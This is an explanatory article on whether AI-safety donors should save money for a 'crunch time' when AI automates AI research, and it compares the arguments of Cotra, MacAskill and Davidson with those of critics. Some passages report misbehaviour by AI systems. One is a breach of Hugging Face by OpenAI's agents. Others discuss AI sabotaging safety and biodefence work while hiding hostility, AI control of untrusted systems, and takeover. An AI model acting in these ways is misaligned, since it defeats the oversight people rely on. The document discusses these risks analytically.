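# Saving Donor Reserves for an AI Crunch Time

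## What a crunch-time reserve is and where the idea comes from

A crunch-time reserve is money that a donor already intends to give away but holds back to spend during a short critical period in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters expect that period to begin when AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. They argue that money spent then could buy far more safety research, policy work and emergency help than the same amount buys today. Critics reply that the money will arrive too late, matter little beside the much larger sums of other donors, or never be spent.

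This became a practical question in 2026, because a very large amount of new charitable money was on its way. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026, he put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected with Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $40 billion, roughly five times the Gates Foundation's annual giving. Berger warned that the total could turn out much higher or lower, because it depends on the valuations of two companies. Whoever controls the money will have to decide how much to spend soon and how much to keep.

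### Transformative AI, the intelligence explosion and crunch time

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on AI's effect, it is harder to water down than the more familiar "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual work. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving who led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, described an example of this watering down in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. On a panel she joined, about seven in ten speakers expected AGI by 2030, which the moderator defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Yet eight in ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed them, they fell back on saying that AGI more or less existed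 already.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply, as each generation of systems helps build the next one faster. Cotra pointed out that several feedback loops could drive this. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms and training data while running on chips that people and existing factories still make. In a fuller loop, AI would also design and manufacture the chips and the machines that make them, back to the raw materials. She expects the software loop to close earlier, and the debate about reserves is mostly about that loop.

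Crunch time, or the window, is the short period, perhaps six months to a few years, between AI largely automating AI research and AI becoming too powerful to control. Most later discussion resembles Cotra's account. She imagined society learning that a leading company had fully or almost fully automated its research. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The systems might not be very dangerous at the start of that period, but by the end they could easily take over the world. Her working figure for this transition was about twelve months if nobody intervenes. Given a clear warning, she would vote to stretch it over ten years or more.

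Before the window opens, AI systems cannot yet do most of the work that donors now pay people to do, and after it closes, on this account, no amount of spending changes the outcome. Cotra said explicitly that a usable window might never exist. If AI jumped to superintelligence within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, nobody would have time to respond, and perhaps nobody would notice. Early systems might also be very good at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety research, which could leave donors with nothing worth buying even after the window opened.

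### What the money would buy

A donor with a reserve needs to choose in advance an observable event that will trigger spending. One candidate would be a leading company's disclosure that AI systems both write and review most changes to its code. Cotra would like companies to publish the share of changes handled this way. Once spending starts, the donor has three main things to buy.

The largest is AI labour, meaning research or other work done by AI systems, which a donor funds by buying model access or computing time. Most of the cost is inference, which means running a trained model rather than training one. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80 per cent of her organisation's grant money went on salaries for human researchers, analysts and advocates. She thought that in a few years most of it might go on access to companies' models or on renting the specialised chips that run them.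 If AI systems become very good at finding security holes in software, for example, a foundation could pay for thousands of copies to search the code behind a power grid and repair the holes before an attacker with similar systems finds them.

Donors could also pay for action in policy windows, short periods when officials and the public are focused enough on a problem to accept a decision they would have rejected earlier. Cotra compared the alarm she has in mind to the weeks of argument between Joe Biden's disastrous debate performance and his leaving the presidential ticket. In an AI crunch time, a reserve might pay for the experts, drafting and meetings behind an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. AI could help work out the terms, but she expects that people from both countries would still have to meet in person to agree to them.

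Emergency research is urgent work on an incident or discovery whose results are most useful within weeks. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated a recent breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. The case shows why fast research is valuable, but it is weak evidence for a reserve, because Redwood already had staff and a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving when the breach happened.

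Some supporters would spread the money more widely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat AI takeover as one "grand challenge" among several, alongside new destructive technologies, the concentration of power and the governance of space. A donor who accepts their list has many more things to fund in crunch time than one who worries only about losing control of AI.

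### How a reserve differs from other savings

A crunch-time reserve most closely resembles patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money for decades to give more later. A patient donor has a low discount rate, valuing a benefit in fifty years nearly as much as the same benefit now. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, one dollar becomes about eleven dollars in fifty years, so waiting achieves more unless good opportunities become eleven times as expensive. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, describe research on how such a donor should spend, given steady interest and diminishing returns.

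A donor who holds a crunch-time reserve expects a particular period, probably within years, when a dollar will do unusual good, and plans to spend the money before that period ends. A patient philanthropist with no such expectation has no reason to spend everything by a particular date. The reserve could be worth holding even if it earned nothing, as long as prices and opportunities during the period were good enough. People who expect an intelligence explosion also tend to expect large gains on AI investments, so they often accept both this argument and the argument for investing now to give more later, but a donor can accept either without the other.

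Personal savings raise separate issues, because the money was never going to charity. Even harsh critics of charitable reserves don't object to personal saving. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks it fine to invest or save for one's own use, but a really bad bet to invest in AI in order to give more away later. A crunch-time reserve also differs from a charity's operating reserve, which is a few months of running costs kept in case income drops. An operating reserve protects against shocks like the FTX Foundation's collapse in 2022, when hundreds of people who had been promised grants faced losing them. The organisation doing the work holds its own operating reserve and spends it when things go badly, while a crunch-time reserve is normally held by a funder, who spends it when the opportunities improve.

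Charitable money can also sit unspent. In the United States, a donor can put money into a donor-advised fund, take the tax benefit at once and choose recipients later. Unlike private foundations, which must pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, these funds have no annual minimum. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who shared the Asterisk stage with Berger, called them a scandal for that reason. Berger was less troubled because he understood that they pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich answered that some donors still leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime. A reserve without a trigger and a plan for spending is hard to tell apart from one of those accounts.

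### How the idea took shape

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, have long debated whether to give now or later. For most of the movement's history, the bulk of its money went unspent, whether or not anyone had decided to save it. Cook and Corlouer cite an estimate that its funds grew by about 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, reaching around $46 billion, and they put spending on AI risk at no more than 3 per cent of the available capital a year.

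AI complicated the decision to save by adding a possible deadline. The 2021 essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* set out a simple mathematical model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest, without knowing when AGI will arrive. The sooner they expect it, the faster they should spend. Donors in the model get no warning that AGI is near, and the model assumes they can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which is close to the point that people now dispute.

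Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model added the possibility of a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI, after which the donor knows the arrival date and spends on last-minute research or influence. In one version donors spend 10 per cent of their money over six months, and in another 20 per cent over a year. This is an early form of the crunch-time reserve, although the paper's main recommendation was for donors to spend more straight away.

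In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Cotra said that last-minute money might achieve a lot because AI systems would do much of the work, so a funder would not have to find and train thousands of people in a few months. Her host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that her organisation might do best to have billions of dollars ready for crunch time, and she agreed that this was the idea. She also said that nobody should wait until crunch time to start acting.

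A stronger version followed in July 2026 in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill and Davidson argued that most philanthropic money should be given during the intelligence explosion rather than before it, and that investments might plausibly multiply ten to a hundred times along the way. They thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

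Within weeks, Carol N (2026) replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post for the charitable funding platform Manifund. She reported that a draft by MacAskill had a large donor giving perhaps 5 per cent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund's own figure was 30 to 50 per cent. Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". In October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed AI labour again in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), along with the case for wealthy donors delegating much of their giving to others.

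### What divides the two sides

Everyone in this dispute would spend something now, and hardly anyone objects to keeping something back. The gap between reserving 5 per cent and 50 per cent comes from disagreements on a handful of questions, the earliest of which is what late money can buy. Some projects have a long lead time, meaning that they take a long time to produce anything, however much money they have. Cotra put stockpiles of protective equipment in this group, along with public familiarity with the idea of a treaty, which she thought takes years to build. AI labour is the best candidate for late spending, provided companies will sell their strongest models at a price donors can pay.

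Donors may also find it hard to tell when crunch time has begun. The leading company might keep its best systems private, and AI systems tend to reach the top scores on standard tests before the results are conclusive. Cotra considered a measured speed-up in a company's own research the clearest signal, but a very late one. A donor who waits for it may miss part of a window that lasts only a year.

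A donor who sees the signal must still be able to act on it. Cotra said that at Open Philanthropy a junior employee would usually identify a grant and pass it up through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval, and she did not think that process was fit for a billion-dollar decision. A donor's aims may also change during the years of saving, so that the money goes elsewhere, a risk known as value drift. To guard against it, MacAskill and Davidson discussed irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a written constitution.

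People disagree most about what money will be worth during crunch time and afterwards. One donor's money loses value when much more arrives from others, which is called crowding out. Manifund's post argues that this will cancel the gains from investing, because the other future donors already hold AI shares too. Reich added that if AGI brings abundance within ten or twenty years, fewer causes may need charity, so people who expect this have reason to spend before then. MacAskill does not think donors must spend all their money before AGI. In the comments under her post, Carol N traced his difference with Mowshowitz to their views of survival. She wrote that MacAskill thinks humanity's possible futures, if it survives, vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who shares that view may still have important things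 to fund after the danger of takeover has passed, but by then leftover money can no longer serve the purpose of a donor whose main aim is to prevent takeover.

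## The case for holding money back

Supporters of a reserve make two arguments, with different consequences for how much to hold and when to spend it. Ajeya Cotra's argument depends on a short window, while Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson's depends on large investment returns and on donors still finding good uses for the money after AGI arrives.

### Cotra's version: money ready for a short window

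Cotra starts from a plan the AI companies already have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that they will use AI more and more in their own safety work as the systems improve. Once AI can do most of AI research, a company could use its systems to make the next generation safe, and that generation could then do the same for the one after it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that many people who worry about AI dismiss this plan as crazy because it relies on the source of the problem to solve the problem. She answers that people have often used general-purpose technologies against the problems those technologies created. For example, police got cars as well as criminals, and computers made hacking possible but also let defenders monitor for it automatically. She accepts that AI is a harder case, because society had far longer than twelve months to adapt to the car.

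A foundation could still help even if the companies already intend to do this. Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that the companies never make the switch. Wiblin stressed in his summary of the interview that none of them has committed to a figure for the share of AI labour it would redirect, and competition will be most intense when the time comes to do it. Cotra imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers putting perhaps 100 of them on safety. Customers won't make up the shortfall, because most people will buy AI to make ordinary goods and services, just as they spend very little on biodefence or moral philosophy today.

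That leaves work for a funder who doesn't need to make a profit. Cotra's foundation, which spends most of its grant money on salaries, would keep funding much the same activities, with AI systems doing more of them. She named four areas in particular.

- Alignment research aims to make AI systems honest and steerable, including the later systems that they help to build. Cotra treats it as the basis for everything else.
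- Cyberdefence covers work such as repairing the software behind power grids.
- Biodefence would include detecting new pathogens sooner, developing medical countermeasures and manufacturing protective equipment. Robots might speed up the manufacturing by then.
- Collective decision-making is the most speculative area. AI might search a huge range of possible policies for the ones that many people would like and trust, or help rival powers agree on how to divide resources in space.

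Wiblin asked why funders should wait for an intelligence explosion instead of buying useful protective work from AI as soon as it becomes available. Cotra mostly agreed, but gave two reasons for focusing on that period. First, with perhaps a year left, projects that produce results quickly become much more valuable than projects that take years. Second, AI systems in crunch time will, by definition, be very good at AI research, so a funder could pay for them to fix their own weaknesses, for example by building a version that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy. Today that would take a lot of human effort for a modest gain.

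### What Cotra's plan needs

The plan works only if there is a period when AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. That period must last at least six months or so even if nobody slows AI development, and people must be able to notice it approaching, which is hard. The AI systems must also be useful for something other than AI research.

A donor needs all four conditions to hold at once, so the plan can be doubtful even if each condition is likely. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the conditions are probably correlated to some extent. For example, a longer window is also easier to notice.

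The last condition depends on the order in which AI systems gain their abilities. Cotra compared systems that are good only at AI research to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which excels at that task but has no wider awareness. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system is not very frightening, because it can't take over anything. Cotra replied that such systems might find a new design or training method through something close to blind search, and that the result might then improve extremely fast.

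Dangerous abilities could also arrive before protective ones. Wiblin's example was an AI system that specialises in modifying viruses. If it appears before any system with broad enough knowledge of medicine and society to design countermeasures, money for AI labour will not help in time.

AI systems might be good at planning but bad at carrying plans out. They could design the right device for stopping a new pathogen and recommend making ten billion of them, but be no help in running the factory. Cotra thinks this is likely because of how developers train AI. A developer can check within moments whether code runs, and a reader can quickly judge whether a white paper looks sensible. Nobody can quickly judge a year spent managing thousands of people and robots, so developers have much less feedback to train on.

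Her own experience suggests a milder version of the same problem. She said AI was already greatly speeding up her friends who do machine learning research, many of them on AI safety, but helped her much less with grant decisions and open-ended thinking. She expects AI to be weaker the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering. If she is right, some of the four areas on her list are better reasons to hold a reserve than others. Donors will probably be able to buy useful AI work on alignment and cyberdefence first. Useful AI work on collective decision-making may come late or not at all, unless her idea of paying for AI systems to improve their own weak areas works.

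All of this assumes that the AI systems are trying to help. Wiblin suggested that distrust matters most for alignment research, where people would be asking an AI system to correct itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do bad work on biodefence too. It would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because clearer thinkers might realise that it was hostile.

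Part of the answer is control, meaning methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Checking everything the systems produce slows the work down, but people who stop checking may give the systems the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control will work on the early systems. A donor should still expect to spend part of any budget for AI labour on checking the work.

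### Pausing, and starting early

Wiblin asked Cotra about the obvious alternative of stopping AI development when the warning comes. She said her plan is compatible with a pause and that she would hope for one, since twelve months is too short to get everything in order. She thinks a large part of what society would do with the extra time is use AI labour for protective work.

She also thinks people should stop treating a pause as all or nothing. By default, nearly all AI labour in crunch time would go towards better AI and more chips, and under a complete stop none would, but society could choose any share in between. It might push AI a little further in a chosen direction, for instance until systems were much better at biodefence but still controllable. She would rather society advance AI gradually than halt for ten years and then make a sudden jump.

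In a slowdown like this, a donor who had prepared for a twelve-month window might find that it lasted ten years. That would leave far more time to check results and correct mistakes, but a donor who had spent the whole reserve in the first year might have no money for the other nine. Cotra's plan works in both the fast and slow cases, but the right rate of spending is very different in each.

Her warning against waiting for crunch time fits her view of it as the point when many tasks that were hard to automate become easier, rather than a completely special period. For now, she wanted her organisation to keep testing how well AI could do its grantees' work, to automate what it could of its own work, and to push grantees to do the same. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, the foundation could move its technical grants towards more mathematical safety research.

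She also suggested separate accounts for money that pays for AI labour. The foundation was already buying ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for many grantees, and a separate account would show whether AI labour's share of spending was growing as fast as AI was improving. If the foundation expected crunch time in six years, it could check whether inference was on track to be a large part of its spending by then. A foundation that followed this advice would raise its spending on AI labour steadily, then use the reserve to raise it much further when crunch time began.

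### MacAskill and Davidson's version: invest now, give during the explosion

Forethought presented MacAskill and Davidson's conversation as an informal discussion of early-stage research. Their case begins with investment returns. They think tenfold to hundredfold returns are plausible and argue that the market does not seem to have priced them in.

Growing money tenfold in five years requires a return of about 58 per cent a year, and growing it a hundredfold requires about 151 per cent. Over ten years, the same multiples require about 26 and 58 per cent a year. Such returns are possible if AI transforms the economy and investors are slow to see it coming, so a donor who counts on them needs to believe both.

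In the comments under Manifund's reply to MacAskill, one reader wrote that if outsized returns were so easy to get, everyone able to follow MacAskill's advice should start a rival to Jane Street, a trading firm. If Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, were certain to keep rising, more people would already have bought it. This reader held as much AI-related stock as possible and objected only to treating the returns as certain. Manifund's side answered that fairly obvious AI investments had beaten the wider stock market by a large margin over the previous couple of years. That is true, but a donor deciding now needs the next tenfold gain, and share prices may already include much of it.

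If an investment multiplies a donor's money by R, and a dollar spent later does v times as much good as a dollar spent now, then waiting does more good when R × v is greater than 1. Cotra's case rests on a large v, so it does not need a high R. With a tenfold return, waiting breaks even if a later dollar does a tenth as much good as one spent now, and with a hundredfold return, a hundredth as much.

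However, R and v are not independent, because an AI boom that raises R also brings the crowding out that lowers v. MacAskill and Davidson list this among the weak points of their case and also discuss whether philanthropists will have worse opportunities in a richer world.

Unlike many earlier writers, MacAskill and Davidson don't treat AGI as a deadline. In the 2021 and 2022 models, donors try to have enough safety work done by the time AGI arrives. MacAskill and Davidson expect a donor to have both more money and better things to buy during the intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges suggests what would still need funding. It also includes the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration, a problem that may hardly exist until after AI has automated research.

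Much of this case depends on an intelligence explosion happening. In November 2026 Forethought published a piece by Davidson on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He argued that recent evidence for shorter timelines is also evidence that an explosion is more likely. An earlier explosion weakens the case for a reserve because investments have less time to grow, but a more likely one strengthens it because the occasion for spending is more likely to come.

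### Hiring, bargains and what to buy

Staffing often limits a charity's growth more than money does. To double its work, a charity has to find good people, train them and learn which of them to trust, and a large grant does not make this quick. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI systems that could truly substitute for human workers would remove this bottleneck. A funder that had found one AI system good at a job could run a thousand copies of it the same week, if it could afford the computing time.

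This depends on the word "truly". If AI does nine-tenths of a job and a person must do the rest, the organisation can grow only until its people have no more hours for that last tenth, and then it has to hire again. Cotra's concern about uneven abilities also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because MacAskill and Davidson want to move more money. MacAskill has a related worry that good philanthropy may depend on lessons people can only learn one after another in the real world, however much thinking AI does for them.

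MacAskill and Davidson's most distinctive claim is that when intellectual work becomes abundant, it should become cheap compared with things that AI can't produce quickly, such as land, raw materials and people's attention. A donor who mainly wants research would then get far more for the same money. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for those who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do.

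They also think that patents stop making sense in such a world, likely in part because years of monopoly are meant to reward slow and expensive invention and are far too generous for something an AI system invented in an afternoon. A donor who saw this early might pay for useful inventions and give them away while companies and governments were still arguing about the rules. Cotra gives some support to the idea that institutions will adapt unevenly. She told 80,000 Hours that red tape makes it harder for governments than for industry to adopt AI, and she feared that regulators might end up with horses and buggies while the companies they regulate drive fast cars. She saw this as a danger, but it also implies that a nimble funder could buy things that slower institutions had not yet thought to buy.

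MacAskill and Davidson's spending ideas overlap with Cotra's. They discuss using AI labour to speed up some fields ahead of others, such as biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). They call this "differential intellectual development". They also include neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics (how to value outcomes with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how groups can combine their members' preferences into a decision). These subjects need little equipment, so AI could in principle do nearly all the work. Cotra's warning still applies, because AI may be weakest in fields where answers are hard to check.

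They also worried that a small elite might get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice while everyone else went without, and discussed what it would take to avoid that. Cotra's short window gives a donor little reason to fund broad access to AI, because it does not directly prevent a takeover. Broad access looks much more important to a donor who expects to be spending money for years after AGI.

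### Three kinds of giving and the 5 per cent figure

Carol N quotes MacAskill as dividing a philanthropist's options into three categories: making the grants they would have made anyway, investing to give more in the coming years, or spending now in ways that let them give more, faster and more effectively when the crucial time comes. MacAskill said that "things in that third category will often actually look the best".

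For example, a donor might have $1 billion and expect it to grow tenfold. Spending $50 million on an ordinary grant today would reduce later giving by $500 million, so the grant would have to do ten times as much good per dollar as later grants to be worthwhile. Spending the same $50 million on preparation would also reduce later giving by $500 million, or 5 per cent of the eventual $10 billion, but it would improve everything the donor does with the other $9.5 billion. The preparation is worthwhile if it makes that money a little over 5 per cent more effective.

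That threshold stays the same whether the investment grows tenfold or a hundredfold. High expected returns are therefore a strong argument against ordinary grants but no argument against preparation. Cotra's advice to test how well AI can do grantees' work is a good example of preparation, because such tests cost little and could improve how billions are spent. The benefits must run out eventually, though, because a funder will learn less from the tenth such project than from the first. Preparation is also worth very little if the donor never gets to spend the reserve.

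Carol N objects that ordinary grants are much the same as preparation. A grant made today helps a new organisation get started, and the funder learns from the results. If she is right, the 5 per cent threshold also applies to much ordinary giving, and MacAskill's own reasoning would support spending much more now.

Carol N is also the source of the 5 per cent that MacAskill would have a large donor give before the end of 2029. She took it from a draft that Forethought had shown to Manifund and a few others, so he may have changed it since. The percentage is of the donor's "current philanthropic budget", which most naturally means all the money the donor intends to give away. On that reading, a donor with $10 billion would give $500 million by the end of 2029, or about $150 million a year from August 2026, when she wrote. At the 30 to 50 per cent that Manifund prefers, the same donor would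 give $3 billion to $5 billion.

MacAskill also put the good opportunities available now at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". That seems hard to reconcile with large donors in general following his 5 per cent advice. Five per cent of Alexander Berger's rough estimate of $400 billion would be $20 billion, or almost $6 billion a year. The two numbers may not conflict, because much of that money is not yet available to spend and much of it will go to causes other than AI. But 5 per cent from the largest new donors would be a big increase on what the field receives today, even though it sounds like almost nothing.

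### Where the two versions part

A funder who follows Cotra loses most of the benefit if they are slow to notice the window or approve grants. MacAskill and Davidson's plan has no cut-off at AGI, so a donor who follows it can miss the opening months and still have a great deal left to do. But their plan relies on very high returns and on the donor's aims staying the same for longer.

Much of the gap comes from the two sides' different goals. Cotra's plan mainly aims to get through the transition without losing control of AI. MacAskill is at least as interested in what happens if humanity succeeds. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025), included in Forethought's research overview *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, is about improving the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to avoiding catastrophes such as extinction.

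As an illustration, suppose that extinction scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 100. Suppose also that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and that the futures in which it survives score 10 on average, because most of them fall far short of what was possible. The expected score is then 9. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10, a gain of 1. Raising the average score of the surviving futures from 10 to 20 would instead raise it to 18, a gain of 9.

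Now suppose that surviving futures already average 90. Removing the risk of extinction would raise the expected score from 81 to 90, and so would making every surviving future perfect. The case for concentrating on survival therefore gets stronger as surviving futures become more alike and closer to the best. A donor would also need to know how far money could reduce the risk of extinction or improve surviving futures, which the example does not show.

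For a donor who believes something like the first set of numbers, less is lost if money comes too late to prevent extinction. Carol N added that such a donor may also see more clearly how to influence the long-run future once the explosion has begun. Today it is hard to know which institution will decide how countries share space, or what rights AI systems will have. During the explosion, specific people may be negotiating these questions, and a donor could pay for the research and advice they need.

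Another commenter in the same discussion, Denkenberger, complained that MacAskill hardly talked about risk in the podcast. This is a fair criticism of the argument's scope, since even a donor who cares mostly about the quality of the future cannot improve it if nobody survives. MacAskill's own work also gives reasons to act early. He and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, and they suggest ways to address them now.

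The case for waiting also depends on the important choices still being open when the money arrives. If, in the first year of the explosion, a few companies and governments settle who controls AI and who may claim resources in space, a donor who shares MacAskill's aims will face nearly the same deadline as Cotra.

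## The case for spending before the window opens

The main published reply to MacAskill and Davidson is Carol N's post for Manifund. Manifund prefers spending 30 to 50 per cent of a donor's budget to MacAskill's 5 per cent. Spread evenly from August 2026, when she wrote the post, to the end of 2029, that comes to roughly 9 to 15 per cent of the budget each year.

Under Manifund's figure, half or more of the money would still be unspent in 2030. Suppose a donor with $10 billion gives away half of it early and the other half grows tenfold, which MacAskill and Davidson think is plausible. The donor would later have $50 billion to spend, so about nine-tenths of their total giving would come late.

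Neither side has published a calculation behind its percentage. Carol N does not derive her range from her arguments, and Forethought's page of MacAskill's articles, *William MacAskill*, lists none on when to give. Her arguments deserve more attention than her range, because one would support giving away far more than half and others would support much less.

### When other donors hold the same shares

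Carol N's main argument is that charitable funding will grow faster than investments in AI. She doubts that many future donors expect an intelligence explosion by 2029 and still keep all their money in cash. Most future donors already hold AI shares. Many own part of OpenAI or Anthropic, have promised to give, and cannot yet sell their shares.

She then adopts the simple rule that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. In her example, a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of the $2 billion total. The donor could instead invest the money until it grows tenfold, but new donors' AI shares would also grow tenfold, so they would give $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1 per cent of the total.

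Under this rule, waiting is better only if the donor's money grows by a larger multiple than total funding does. Ten billion dollars is half of $20 billion, so total funding in the later year would have to be less than $20 billion. In Carol N's example, it is fifty times that amount.

She made up these figures as an illustration, but her conclusion would hold even if they were far off. Berger's rough estimate implies about $40 billion a year across all causes, not only AI. If that grew tenfold to $400 billion, the donor's $10 billion would be about 2.4 per cent of the total, including their own money. The donor would keep a half share only if everyone else spent no more than $10 billion on the same work, a fortieth of that $400 billion.

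If every donor holds the same shares, the investment return makes no difference here, because a boom multiplies all their money equally. The donor's share of the total would fall to about 1 per cent whether AI shares stayed flat or rose a hundredfold. The fall comes entirely from new donors becoming able to spend. To avoid it by investing well, the donor would have to beat the others' investments roughly a hundredfold. Manifund made a similar point in the comments, accepting that AI investments would do very well but predicting that philanthropic giving would grow much more.

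Crowding out therefore depends on whether the new money arrives before the window opens. According to *AI #181*, the August 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market. Employees usually can't sell until some months after a listing, and new donors then need time to decide what to fund. If crunch time began during that delay, the pool might still be close to today's $2 billion, and a donor who had waited would have lost nothing to crowding out.

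### Does impact follow a donor's share?

Taken literally, the rule implies that philanthropy does the same total good no matter how much donors spend, so a field with $2 billion would achieve as much as one with $1 trillion. That may be roughly right when donors compete for something fixed, such as the attention of a small group of officials. It is much less plausible for medical countermeasures or software repairs, where a second project can add a lot even after someone else has paid for the first.

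For small donors, though, the rule gives nearly the same answers as the more familiar assumption that each doubling of total funding adds the same amount of good. Under that assumption, a dollar does half as much good when total funding is twice as large. This is a steep but not absurd rate of diminishing returns.

The result changes with a gentler curve, such as one where total good rises with the square root of total funding, so that four times the money does twice the good. The table compares waiting with giving $1 billion now, when other donors also give $1 billion. A figure above 100 per cent means waiting does more good.

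| Rise in AI shares | Donor's later money | Other donors' money that year | Waiting compared with giving now, if impact follows share | Waiting compared with giving now, on the square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $100 billion | 2% | 12% |
| Tenfold | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 2% | 38% |
| Hundredfold | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 2% | 120% |

On the square-root curve, giving now is still much better than waiting if shares rise tenfold. Waiting becomes better once shares have risen about 69-fold. But $10 trillion a year in donations would be nearly a tenth of today's world economy, so the last row makes sense only if AI has made the world far richer. Carol N's conclusion is therefore fairly safe at the lower end of the returns that MacAskill and Davidson expect, but uncertain at the upper end. Cook and Corlouer, whose model uses diminishing returns instead of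 shares, also favour spending more now.

Both curves rest on the assumption that money can do the same things in either period, which supporters of a reserve deny. If AI labour removed the hiring bottleneck, charities could use much larger sums before returns fell. On Carol N's own rule, waiting would still be better if the field as a whole could do more than fifty times as much good in the later year as in this one. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the world's safety research during that year could believe this, but nobody has evidence that would settle it.

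The size of the later pool also depends on what the donor wants to fund. New donors may put most of their money into medicine, poverty or the better-known parts of AI safety, and few may support population ethics or the governance of space. Later funding for such work could easily stay below $20 billion a year. Crowding out is therefore a weaker objection to saving for MacAskill's more unusual interests than to saving for alignment research, which many of the new donors are likely to support because they work at AI companies.

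### Mowshowitz's objection

Carol N thinks a late dollar will be worth less, and Mowshowitz thinks it will be worth very little in any outcome. In *AI #181* he advises anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. He argues that by the time a saver is ready to give, everyone may be dead or humanity may have already lost. If humanity is winning instead, funding will be abundant and the moments when money mattered most will have passed.

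Cotra's window comes before anyone has won or lost, so Mowshowitz's objection is much stronger against giving after AGI, which MacAskill defends, than against a reserve for the months before control becomes impossible. MacAskill also has an answer for the winning case, because he thinks donors could still influence how good the future turns out to be.

Saving can make sense even if the in-between case is unlikely. Suppose late money has a 90% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of doing as much good per dollar as money spent today. A donor whose money grows tenfold would break even in expectation by waiting. If late money instead did five times as much good per dollar in the 10% case, waiting would do five times as much expected good as spending now.

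But crowding out applies in that tenth future too. Saving helps only if the outcome is still open and good projects are still short of money. Mowshowitz evidently doubts that both will be true at once. They might be if the window opens before the new donors are ready, or if other donors are slow to fund unfamiliar work.

His other complaint is that investing in AI speeds up the problem the donor hopes to solve. The size of this effect is unclear. Someone who buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company, although higher share prices make it cheaper for the company to raise money. A donor who follows Cotra could avoid the issue by holding government bonds, since her case does not need high returns, but MacAskill and Davidson's case depends on the gains from investing in AI.

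Despite his harsh language, Mowshowitz accepts that donors may hedge across possible futures. A modest reserve seems compatible with that if the donor is already spending heavily.

### Who would be directing the money

Carol N also objects to leaving the spending to AI, quoting MacAskill as saying that a donor could "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Waiting for AI to improve and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to her like letting AI take over. She would rather donors spend money and expand the beneficial uses of AI while people still have some power and some control over AI.

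Her objection points to a circularity in the plan. Donors can be confident that an AI system is aligned well enough to run a foundation only once much of the alignment research they were saving for is done. Without that confidence, they would be giving money and authority to a system that may work against them. Delegating to AI therefore suits a donor saving for other problems, as MacAskill partly is, better than one saving for alignment.

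This objection applies less to Cotra's plan, because people would decide what to fund. The pressure to delegate would still grow with the volume of work, because a handful of grantmakers could not read thousands of AI-written reports a week.

Carol N wants donors to expand their use of AI labour now, because AI can already do many tasks even though it cannot fully replace people. *AI #181* relays one small sign that she may be right. John Wentworth works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He found that over the previous few months Anthropic's model Claude had finally begun to speed up his research meaningfully. This is one researcher's impression, but it concerns abstract, hard-to-check work, which Cotra expected AI to help with late. The more useful work donors can already buy from AI, the less they gain by waiting.

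### Organisations and practice

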